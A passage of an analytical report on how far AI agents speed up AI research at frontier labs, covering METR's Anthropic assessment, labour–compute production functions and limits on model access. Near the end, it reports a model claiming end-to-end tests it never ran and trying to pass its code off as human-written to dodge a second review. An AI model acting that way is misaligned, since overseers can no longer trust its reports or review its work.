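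The low score on inference code is harder to reconcile with Opus 5.5's success at writing a serving system in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues. But that system had to serve only one model on one machine, whereas OpenAI's code has to serve many models and millions of users and work with the company's other software. An agent may therefore be able to build a good small system well before anyone can trust it to change a large one. If so, agents lower the talent barrier more for a newcomer with a small, clean codebase than for one that wants to operate at a frontier lab's scale.

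More than half of the longer tasks (four to eight hours) that agents completed successfully at OpenAI in the six months before September involved at least one human intervention. If agents completed 60% of such tasks overall, for example, they completed fewer than 30% without help. The figure would count a trivial correction the same as an insight that saved the project.

OpenAI nonetheless announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for frequent steering, so the claim is compatible with the intervention figures. The system still needs a supervisor who knows what to ask for.

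### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

OpenAI's measurements show that researchers hand over more work to agents and that agents finish more of it. They don't show whether better models arrive sooner as a result. METR (2026) pointed out in July that accounts of AI's contributions favour successes, and that we can see a faster trend in capabilities only once the improved models exist. In November, METR published the most direct attempt to measure such a trend inside a lab.

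According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to its unreleased models.

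METR compared the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

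Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, achieving in one year what would previously have taken nearly two. METR offers two possible reasons the figure is lower when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the earlier one, that share means AI added about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. If the true pace is 1.4 times the earlier one, AI added only 0.32. From these figures alone, an outsider could reasonably believe that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by about a third or by about three-quarters.

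METR saw more evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR admits that readers must therefore trust its judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

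There are some reasons to trust it anyway. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, remarks that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it probably wasn't just finding what it expected. However, METR relies on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

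### What the index measures

The 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a simple average of scores would change whenever someone added a harder test. The index instead uses the estimates of each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty that best fit all the scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

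Suppose a model's ability rises by ten points on such a scale. On a typical curve, its score might rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark that matches its starting ability, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% on one that is far too easy for it. A few faulty questions could hide the smaller change. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes each new model's place on the scale less certain. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty with public models.

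The index covers tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far rising scores on such tasks reflect ability in the wider world. A lab could double the growth of its index by concentrating on skills that benchmarks reward. The index also does not show why a lab's models improved, so METR had to judge AI's contribution from other evidence.

Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding recent internal models, which few outsiders can test, raised the estimate from Anthropic's earlier figure of about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

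### A rival explanation for the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a change in training methods might have. The blogger nostalgebraist examines Anthropic and OpenAI separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but nostalgebraist found that this speed-up occurred at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress stayed on its old trend until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor.

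Agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up that year. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning is the natural explanation, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. If agents had then doubled the pace again, at least one of the two labs should have sped up twice, but the public data shows no second speed-up at either.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about why the pace is still high. Its disagreement deserves some weight because it saw internal figures on reinforcement learning and training compute, the data needed to test nostalgebraist's explanation. However, outsiders can't check METR's argument because Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI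 research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

OpenAI's next few models should provide a better test. Its researchers began using agents on a large scale only around June, and models trained with that help would appear in public data some months later. If agents are the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should show a second acceleration. If it doesn't, reasoning training becomes the more likely explanation for both labs.

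### Why researchers misjudge their own speed

Labs ask their researchers how much faster AI makes them. The best-known reason to distrust the answers is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

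The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, but it is still good evidence about self-reports. Developers notice the typing that AI saves them but easily forget the time they spend waiting, checking and correcting. They don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they have no direct comparison to correct their impression.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the data left out the people who value AI most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to define. According to METR's progress report, some developers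 also withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, probably by more than the raw data show, but it could not say by how much.

Staff surveys inside labs have these problems and some of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic used one in a risk report to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was flawed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on material the public could not see.

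More recent self-reports claim large gains. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold gain from internal models. Anthropic also published a fourfold figure for its Mythos model, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that could mean. On the most literal reading, the company would be as well off if its technical employees had no AI but could each fit four hours of work into every hour. The post considers that very unlikely.

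Survey estimates of speedup can be inflated partly because they count work that nobody would have done without AI. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to make ten charts in a day, each of which would once have taken a day. Without the agent, the researcher would have made only the one chart that mattered. The researcher could honestly report a tenfold speedup, but that figure would be a poor measure of the project's progress.

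Counting lines of code avoids relying on surveys, but it also inflates the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nonetheless calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as before, the figure implies that each researcher's output more than doubled, but some of his colleagues disagree.

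The result of such a calculation depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose research output grows with the square root of useful code, because research also needs other things. Eight times as much useful code then raises output 2.8-fold. But if agents write four times as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code is only twice as much useful code, and output rises 1.4-fold. A lab may also gain less than each of its researchers does, because experiments still need chips.

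Official statements can also understate the speedup. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private version. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, treats a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

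### What an outside team could expect

All of this evidence comes from organisations whose staff know how to train frontier models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, these experts choose which tasks to delegate, step in when an agent goes wrong and decide whether to trust the results. The measured gains therefore come from agents and experts working together, and an outside team without such experts would get only part of them.

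The ability to notice failures may matter most. Suppose agents do 46 of 100 tasks correctly, as in OpenAI's November figure for two-to-four-hour tasks. Experts who catch 90% of the failures accept about 51 results, and roughly 90% of those are correct. A team that catches only half of the failures accepts 73 results, and 63% of those are correct. If the next stage of the project depends on five accepted results, the chance that all five are correct is 57% for the experts and 10% for the other team. These catch rates are invented and real errors are not independent, but the same agents can be worth much less to people who can't tell when they have failed. Most of this disadvantage goes away where a program can check the result.

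In some kinds of work, agents might help outsiders more than they help labs. An outsider has no office hours to attend and no senior engineer to ask, so an agent that can watch a training run or find out why a job crashed is more useful to them. OpenAI's agents do this well partly because they can read the company's own code and records. A team that builds on open-source tools, whose documentation and past bugs are public, would probably get much of the same benefit, though less with problems that only frontier labs have seen.

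Faster progress at the labs also makes the leader harder to catch. If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, a follower six months behind has the same capability gap as one that was twelve months behind at the old pace. Agents therefore help a small team rebuild an old model but leave it further behind the newest one, unless the team speeds up as much as the lab does.

METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Until it can, a team without people who can do this work will not get it done by running more agents.

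## Whether more agent labour can make up for less computing power

If agents could do every kind of research work, a small team could buy as much expert labour as it could afford, but it would still have far fewer chips than a frontier lab for testing its ideas. Extra labour might make up for this if agents reasoned more about each experiment and ran fewer of them. But if every good idea has to pass a test that needs a lot of computing power, more agents would mostly add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

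Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that if AI labour were abundant, the running time of experiments would be the main limit on progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

### A formula for the rate of progress

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Here the output, R, is the rate of software progress, or how fast a developer finds better ways to train models. The inputs are research labour, L, and experiment compute, C. All three are measured relative to a frontier lab without AI help, which has L = 1, C = 1 and R = 1.

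The simplest version is the Cobb–Douglas function, here with equal weights:

R = L^0.5 × C^0.5

A team with as much labour as the lab but a tenth of its compute progresses at about 32% of the lab's rate. To keep pace, it needs ten times the lab's labour, because 10^0.5 × 0.1^0.5 = 1. But the lab has agents too, and if they multiply its labour by ten, it progresses about 3.2 times as fast as before. The team then needs a hundred times the lab's original labour to match it.

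In other cases labour and compute are complements, so that neither is much use without the other. One formula for this is:

R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C)

For a team with a tenth of the lab's compute, 0.5/C is 5. Adding labour shrinks 0.5/L towards zero but doesn't change the 5, so the team can't exceed 20% of the lab's rate however many agents it runs. With the same amount of labour as the lab, it would already reach 18%.

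The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A lab that minimises its costs will then use twice as much compute per researcher if the elasticity is 1 (Cobb–Douglas), but only 41% more if it is 0.5, as in the formula for complements. An elasticity of 2.58, which is one published estimate for leading labs, would mean about six times as much. The team's prospects depend heavily on this number:

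| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed to match a lab without AI help | Labour needed to match a lab with a tenfold labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times the lab's | 13 times the lab's original labour |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | No amount (at most 20% of the lab's rate) | No amount (at most 11%) |

Labour in this table means useful work, which grows more slowly than the number of agents because people or agents working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. If useful work grew with the square root of the number of agents, a hundredfold increase in work would take ten thousand times as many agents. Duplication may be severe among copies of one model, which kept arriving at the same method in ResearchGym.

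### Agents need chips too

In the table, a team can add labour without giving up compute. That is true of volunteers, but agents run on chips, and a team that rents agents spends money it could have spent on experiments.

If agents do all the research at both the lab and the team, a team with a tenth of the lab's total budget that splits its money as the lab does gets a tenth of the agents and a tenth of the experiments. Both formulas then give a tenth of the lab's rate, as does any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles the output. A different split won't help if the lab has already found the best one. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, the best split is half and half, and a team that put 90% of its budget into agents would fall from 10% of the lab's rate to 6%.

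This limits how much the elasticity matters, because a poor team can't get ten times a rich lab's labour when both buy it in the same market. Duplicated effort narrows the gap between them, because the lab wastes more of its larger workforce. If ten times the total effort produces only about three times the progress, a team with a tenth of the lab's effort progresses at about a third of the lab's rate rather than a tenth.

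In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no public data on how much of the labs' compute goes to agents. They quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. They assume that spending on agents was still small next to salaries and experiments. If so, labs that could have moved chips from experiments to agents had mostly chosen not to, which suggests that they expected more from another experiment than from another agent. The 100-fold growth suggests that they were changing their minds.

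### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the main attempt to estimate the elasticity, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the research compute per employee and the wage relative to the price of compute. If compute per employee rises by 2% whenever relative wages rise by 1%, the elasticity is 2.

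The first model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. They replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

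Invented numbers show how one history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a lab responds by using a hundred times as much per researcher. The elasticity is 2 when measured in raw compute. Suppose also that frontier training runs come to use a thousand times as much compute over the same years. A frontier-sized experiment is then a hundred times more expensive relative to wages, and the lab can afford only a tenth as many per researcher, so the elasticity measured in experiments is 0.5.

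The right measure for a small team depends on the model it wants to build. To improve on the current best model, it probably needs experiments near that model's size, so the pessimistic estimate is more relevant. A team that wants to rebuild a model trained with a tenth of the compute can run smaller experiments, and with a tenth of the leading lab's research compute it can run as many of them as the lab can run at the larger size. A shortage of experiments therefore mainly hinders teams trying to catch the leader.

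Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the estimates as long as it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every lab in every year, so the near-zero elasticity depends entirely on how headcounts changed. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites.

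Spending shares give a rough estimate of the exponents. In an online discussion of the paper, Whitfill cited a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the Cobb–Douglas formula is right and OpenAI minimised its costs, the exponents equal the spending shares, 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. The team with a tenth of the compute would then need 27 times the lab's labour, not ten times. Whitfill also thinks the elasticity may change over time, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stall as the elasticity falls below 1.

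Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an indirect argument from Epoch AI: inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy, which is a reason to expect the same in AI research. But experiment compute has grown by many orders of magnitude since the early 2010s. If the formula for complements had held all along with today's weights, hiring more researchers in those years would have achieved almost nothing, which is hard to believe. This objection works against the version with raw compute, but it is much weaker if the compute needed for a useful experiment grows along with the best models.

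Some forecasts assume that progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress. Software alone cannot produce runaway progress in that model, but this result follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't independent evidence about how easily labour can substitute for compute.

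Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive. They want labs to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking managers how much twice as many researchers would speed up progress may be too imprecise. By the formulas above, doubling the researchers alone speeds up progress by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell those apart. With ten times the researchers, progress would be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.6 times as fast, so asking about a tenfold increase would be more useful, though it is further from anything managers have seen. Labs could also release better spending data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the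 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but estimating an elasticity would take a series of snapshots.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the pace of progress at Anthropic to the amount of labour that must lie behind it:

1. Overall progress has roughly doubled, on METR's estimate. It comes from larger training runs and better methods. Training compute is not growing faster than before, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
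2. Better methods take both labour and experiments. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights and unchanged experiment compute, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

If two-thirds of normal progress comes from better methods, those methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they account for only half, they have to improve three times as fast.

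A tenfold uplift here means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every calendar day. Adding nine colleagues per researcher would help much less, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much however many people it hired.

The answer is sensitive to the exponent on labour. Redwood Research had already worked out in April how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Its preferred exponent is 0.55, but it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible:

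| Basis | Labour uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research's formula, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| Redwood Research's formula, labour exponent 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project's forecasting model, as Redwood Research reads it | About 8 times |
| Redwood Research's formula, labour exponent 0.3 | 21 times |
| Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview | About 40 times |

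Anthropic's figure differs from the others. It comes from the company's statement that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain in its staff survey, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research is very sceptical that a true 40-fold acceleration would only double the pace, and suspects that the survey measured something less strict.

The result depends just as much on the starting figure. By METR's lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, AI may have raised the pace only 1.32-fold. The first two steps then give a labour uplift of about 2.2.

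The assumption about experiment compute is the weakest, because a lab can expand its experiments without training larger models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers had become faster would have a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast and experiment compute has also risen to 2.5 times its expected level, the labour uplift needed in the second step of Cotra's estimate is 2.5 instead of 6.25.

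Cotra notes that the final estimate of ten is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. This agreement is weak support, because people have judged their own speed badly before. Kwa instead used a Cobb–Douglas formula in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else. If coding was a third of the job, eight times as much code doubles output even when nothing else gets faster. Even for someone who only wrote code, eight times as much code could raise output at most eightfold. An uplift of ten therefore requires agents to have sped up the thinking, reading and planning as well, or to have improved a great deal since Anthropic counted the code in the second quarter.

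The evidence seems to support a labour uplift of between two and ten. An uplift in the upper half of that range would also be evidence about the elasticity. Under the formula for complements, a lab with unchanged experiment compute can at most double its rate of software progress, so a 2.5-fold speed-up from labour alone would rule that formula out. A small team could then replace compute with labour more easily than the pessimistic estimate implies, but the leader would already have several times as much labour.

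### Ideas get harder to find

A production function gives the rate of progress at one moment. Over time, most fields need increasing research effort to keep improving at the same rate, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in fields ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. For AI, they estimate that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have each roughly tripled every year. At those rates, methods become twice as efficient with each doubling of effort, and progress slows if effort stops growing.

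Diminishing returns help a team that is behind, because it still has the easier ideas left to find. If the team's effort stays at a fifth of the lab's as both grow, its efficiency settles at about a fifth of the lab's. If efficiency triples every year, the team's methods are then about a year and a half behind. This calculation assumes that the team finds everything for itself, so published methods would shorten the lag. The lag would grow if the lab's effort pulled further ahead.

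The lab's progress could keep accelerating without extra people or chips if better models produced enough research to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gaining one point on the index requires training methods that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. A model that scores one point higher would therefore need to raise research effort by at least about 15%.

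Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point, and even that relies on Anthropic's survey. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cotra's tenfold uplift is a gain in labour, and over the same 16 points it would come to about 15% per point. That appears to match the threshold, but under Cotra's formula research effort rises only with the square root of labour, or by about 7% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true figure to be rising, so a result below the threshold today is weak evidence about next year.

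According to Mowshowitz, METR has so far observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But some kinds of improvement have a fixed limit. If software already gets half of the theoretical performance out of a chip, no agent can more than double its speed. Agents may reach the limit of such work quickly and then make slower progress on the design of the model itself, where testing an idea takes more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

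### Getting more from each chip

Agents can also reduce the compute that research needs. If a team halves the compute it needs for the same research, C rises from 0.1 to 0.2. In the formula for complements, this raises the team's ceiling from a fifth of the lab's rate to two-fifths. Under Cobb–Douglas, it halves the labour the team needs to match the lab's rate, from ten times the lab's labour to five times.

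Speeding up code is the most dependable way for agent labour to make up for less computing power, because a program can check the gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covers a single well-specified task and compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

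A newcomer probably has more to gain from such work than a frontier lab, whose engineers have spent years removing waste. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. That is worth having on a budget of billions, but it barely changes how many experiments the company can run. A team whose code gets only 20% of the possible performance out of its chips could get 150% more out of them by reaching 50%.

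Smaller experiments could save far more compute. If researchers can predict a method's full-size performance from a run a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. The K2 Team already worked this way, but frontier labs do too. A team therefore closes the gap only if its agents can make these predictions from smaller runs than the labs' researchers and agents can.

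Results from small training runs can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training methods have improved 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over three years, these rates compound to about 16-fold and 3-fold. Some of the most valuable methods therefore show little benefit in small runs, and a team that judged ideas only by such runs would discard them. The difference may partly reflect what labs looked for, since a company that expects to keep scaling up has little reason to develop methods for small models. Agents that searched for such methods might find more than the past rate suggests, though the methods would be most useful to a team content with a small model.

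Choosing better experiments would save compute at any scale, but agents chose poorly in both InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations. To make up for having a tenth as many chips as a large lab, a team needs agents that choose experiments better than the lab's agents do, because the lab can tolerate more wasted experiments.

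## Who can use the best agents, and what they cost to run

Whether agents can help a small team catch up with the labs also depends on whether the team can get the same agents and afford to use them. If it can't, automation may widen the gap that many people expect it to close.

### How long labs keep a model to themselves

The clearest dates are for Anthropic's Mythos class of models. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. At that point, the only users outside the company were selected organisations that defend computer networks or run critical software. Other customers first got a model of this class nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's staff presumably had Mythos Preview for some time before April, so their lead over other customers was longer than nine weeks.

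The one advantage of waiting was a lower price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

METR reports that the time horizon doubles every 129 days. At that rate, it becomes about 1.4 times as long in nine weeks. That is a modest lead, but the labs get it again with each new model. METR's assessment in October already covered Anthropic models that the public could not use. Mink, in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*, points out that early access also gives researchers time to work out how to use a new model before anyone else has it.

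A lab's own researchers don't always have free use of its best model either. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and confined it to more secure research environments. The number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models.

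Anthropic's staff could use Mythos 5 weeks before newcomers could use Fable 5, its more restricted twin. That gave them a better assistant in the meantime, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that after extensive internal use, Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one case, the model reported that it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

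### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months on hacking tasks, according to the AISI and Epoch AI comparisons from earlier in 2026. The gap may be smaller on machine-learning engineering. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi et al., 2026) tested several models on MLE-bench Lite, which consists of 22 of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle contests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, won medals in 72.7% of them, the same share as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April.

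That suggests a lag of about three months, but the test is coarse. Each contest counts for 4.5 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model ranked just above Kimi K3, leads it by one contest. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newest ones.

The lag behind a lab's internal models is longer because it includes the weeks before release. If an open-weight model is six months behind the best released model, which is two months behind the best internal one, the total lag is eight months. On METR's trend, the lab's agents could then finish tasks about 3.7 times as long as the open-weight model's agents could. This assumes that the hacking results carry over to AI research, which nobody has shown.

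### Limits on help with building frontier models

Customers who buy access to a released model do not always get its full ability. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. One set checks for work that would speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic's examples are building pre-training pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. A separate safeguard covers attempts at distillation.

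In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request and the user gets a notice. When a program calls the model directly, Anthropic by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, though developers can choose to have another model answer. An agent working overnight on someone's pre-training code could therefore stop if its scaffold can't handle a refusal.

Anthropic says it is concerned that it might speed up other developers of powerful AI "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It adds that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. In the original version of the passage, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic also cites recent models' ability to speed up their own development.

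Users could not see that version of the limit. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective. The original text, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, and a light form of fine-tuning. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible after researchers complained. The revised system card is dated 11 June, two days after the launch.

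Anthropic expected the original limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These few customers are the ones trying to do what a frontier lab does. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average amount, the limit would affect about 30% of their requests. Organisations that build models probably send far more than the average, which would make the share lower.

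Anthropic says the limit should not affect the vast majority of AI research. A team that fine-tunes an existing model would probably notice little difference. A team writing its own large-scale training system would lose Fable 5's help with some of the work for which experienced people are hardest to find. It would use Opus 4.8 instead, which is also a good agent and handled all the research engineering in the shadow evaluations, so the team would lose only Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8.

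Users can also lose access to a model entirely. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US export control directive. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic, and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so a project that depended on the model would have been without it for 19 days.

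### What outside testers could measure

The limit on Fable 5 also affects what the public can learn about agents as researchers. Kirgis and colleagues deferred Fable 5 to a planned follow-up to their shadow evaluations. *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the limit kept the team from testing Fable 5 in full.

The study's two research questions, about a model's personality traits and about detecting changes in tabular data, don't resemble Anthropic's examples of restricted work, so a full test might have run with few interruptions. But Anthropic had warned that its new classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests, and a few blocked or redirected requests could change the result of a six-day run. Now that the limit is visible, a tester can at least count those requests. Under the hidden version, a tester could not have known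 whether a poor result was due to the model's ability or the limit.

The team did give Fable 5 the smaller job of reading the pilot runs' logs and repairing the scaffold. Buntz reports that it relied heavily on a single example and replaced some rules of thumb with others, without fixing the underlying failures. This was one informal trial, but it gives no sign that the stronger model would have avoided the other agents' mistakes.

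Some outsiders get closer to the full model. METR tested Mythos 5 before launch, and Anthropic reports that the results agreed with its own conclusion about the model's research ability. Anthropic also gives chosen evaluators versions without some of the usual safety training. The public evidence therefore comes from a few testers who work by arrangement with the lab and a larger group who test what any customer can buy. Poor results from the larger group are weaker evidence about what a lab's own staff can do.

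### A small model trained to do the engineering

Nobody can suspend a model that a team has already downloaded. In October, Du and colleagues at East China Normal University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described MLExpert, which suggests that such a model can be very good at well-specified tasks.

They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. At two bytes per parameter it takes up about 70 gigabytes, so it fits on one high-end chip. On MLE-bench Lite it won medals in 37.9% of contests. Three stages of further training nearly doubled that:

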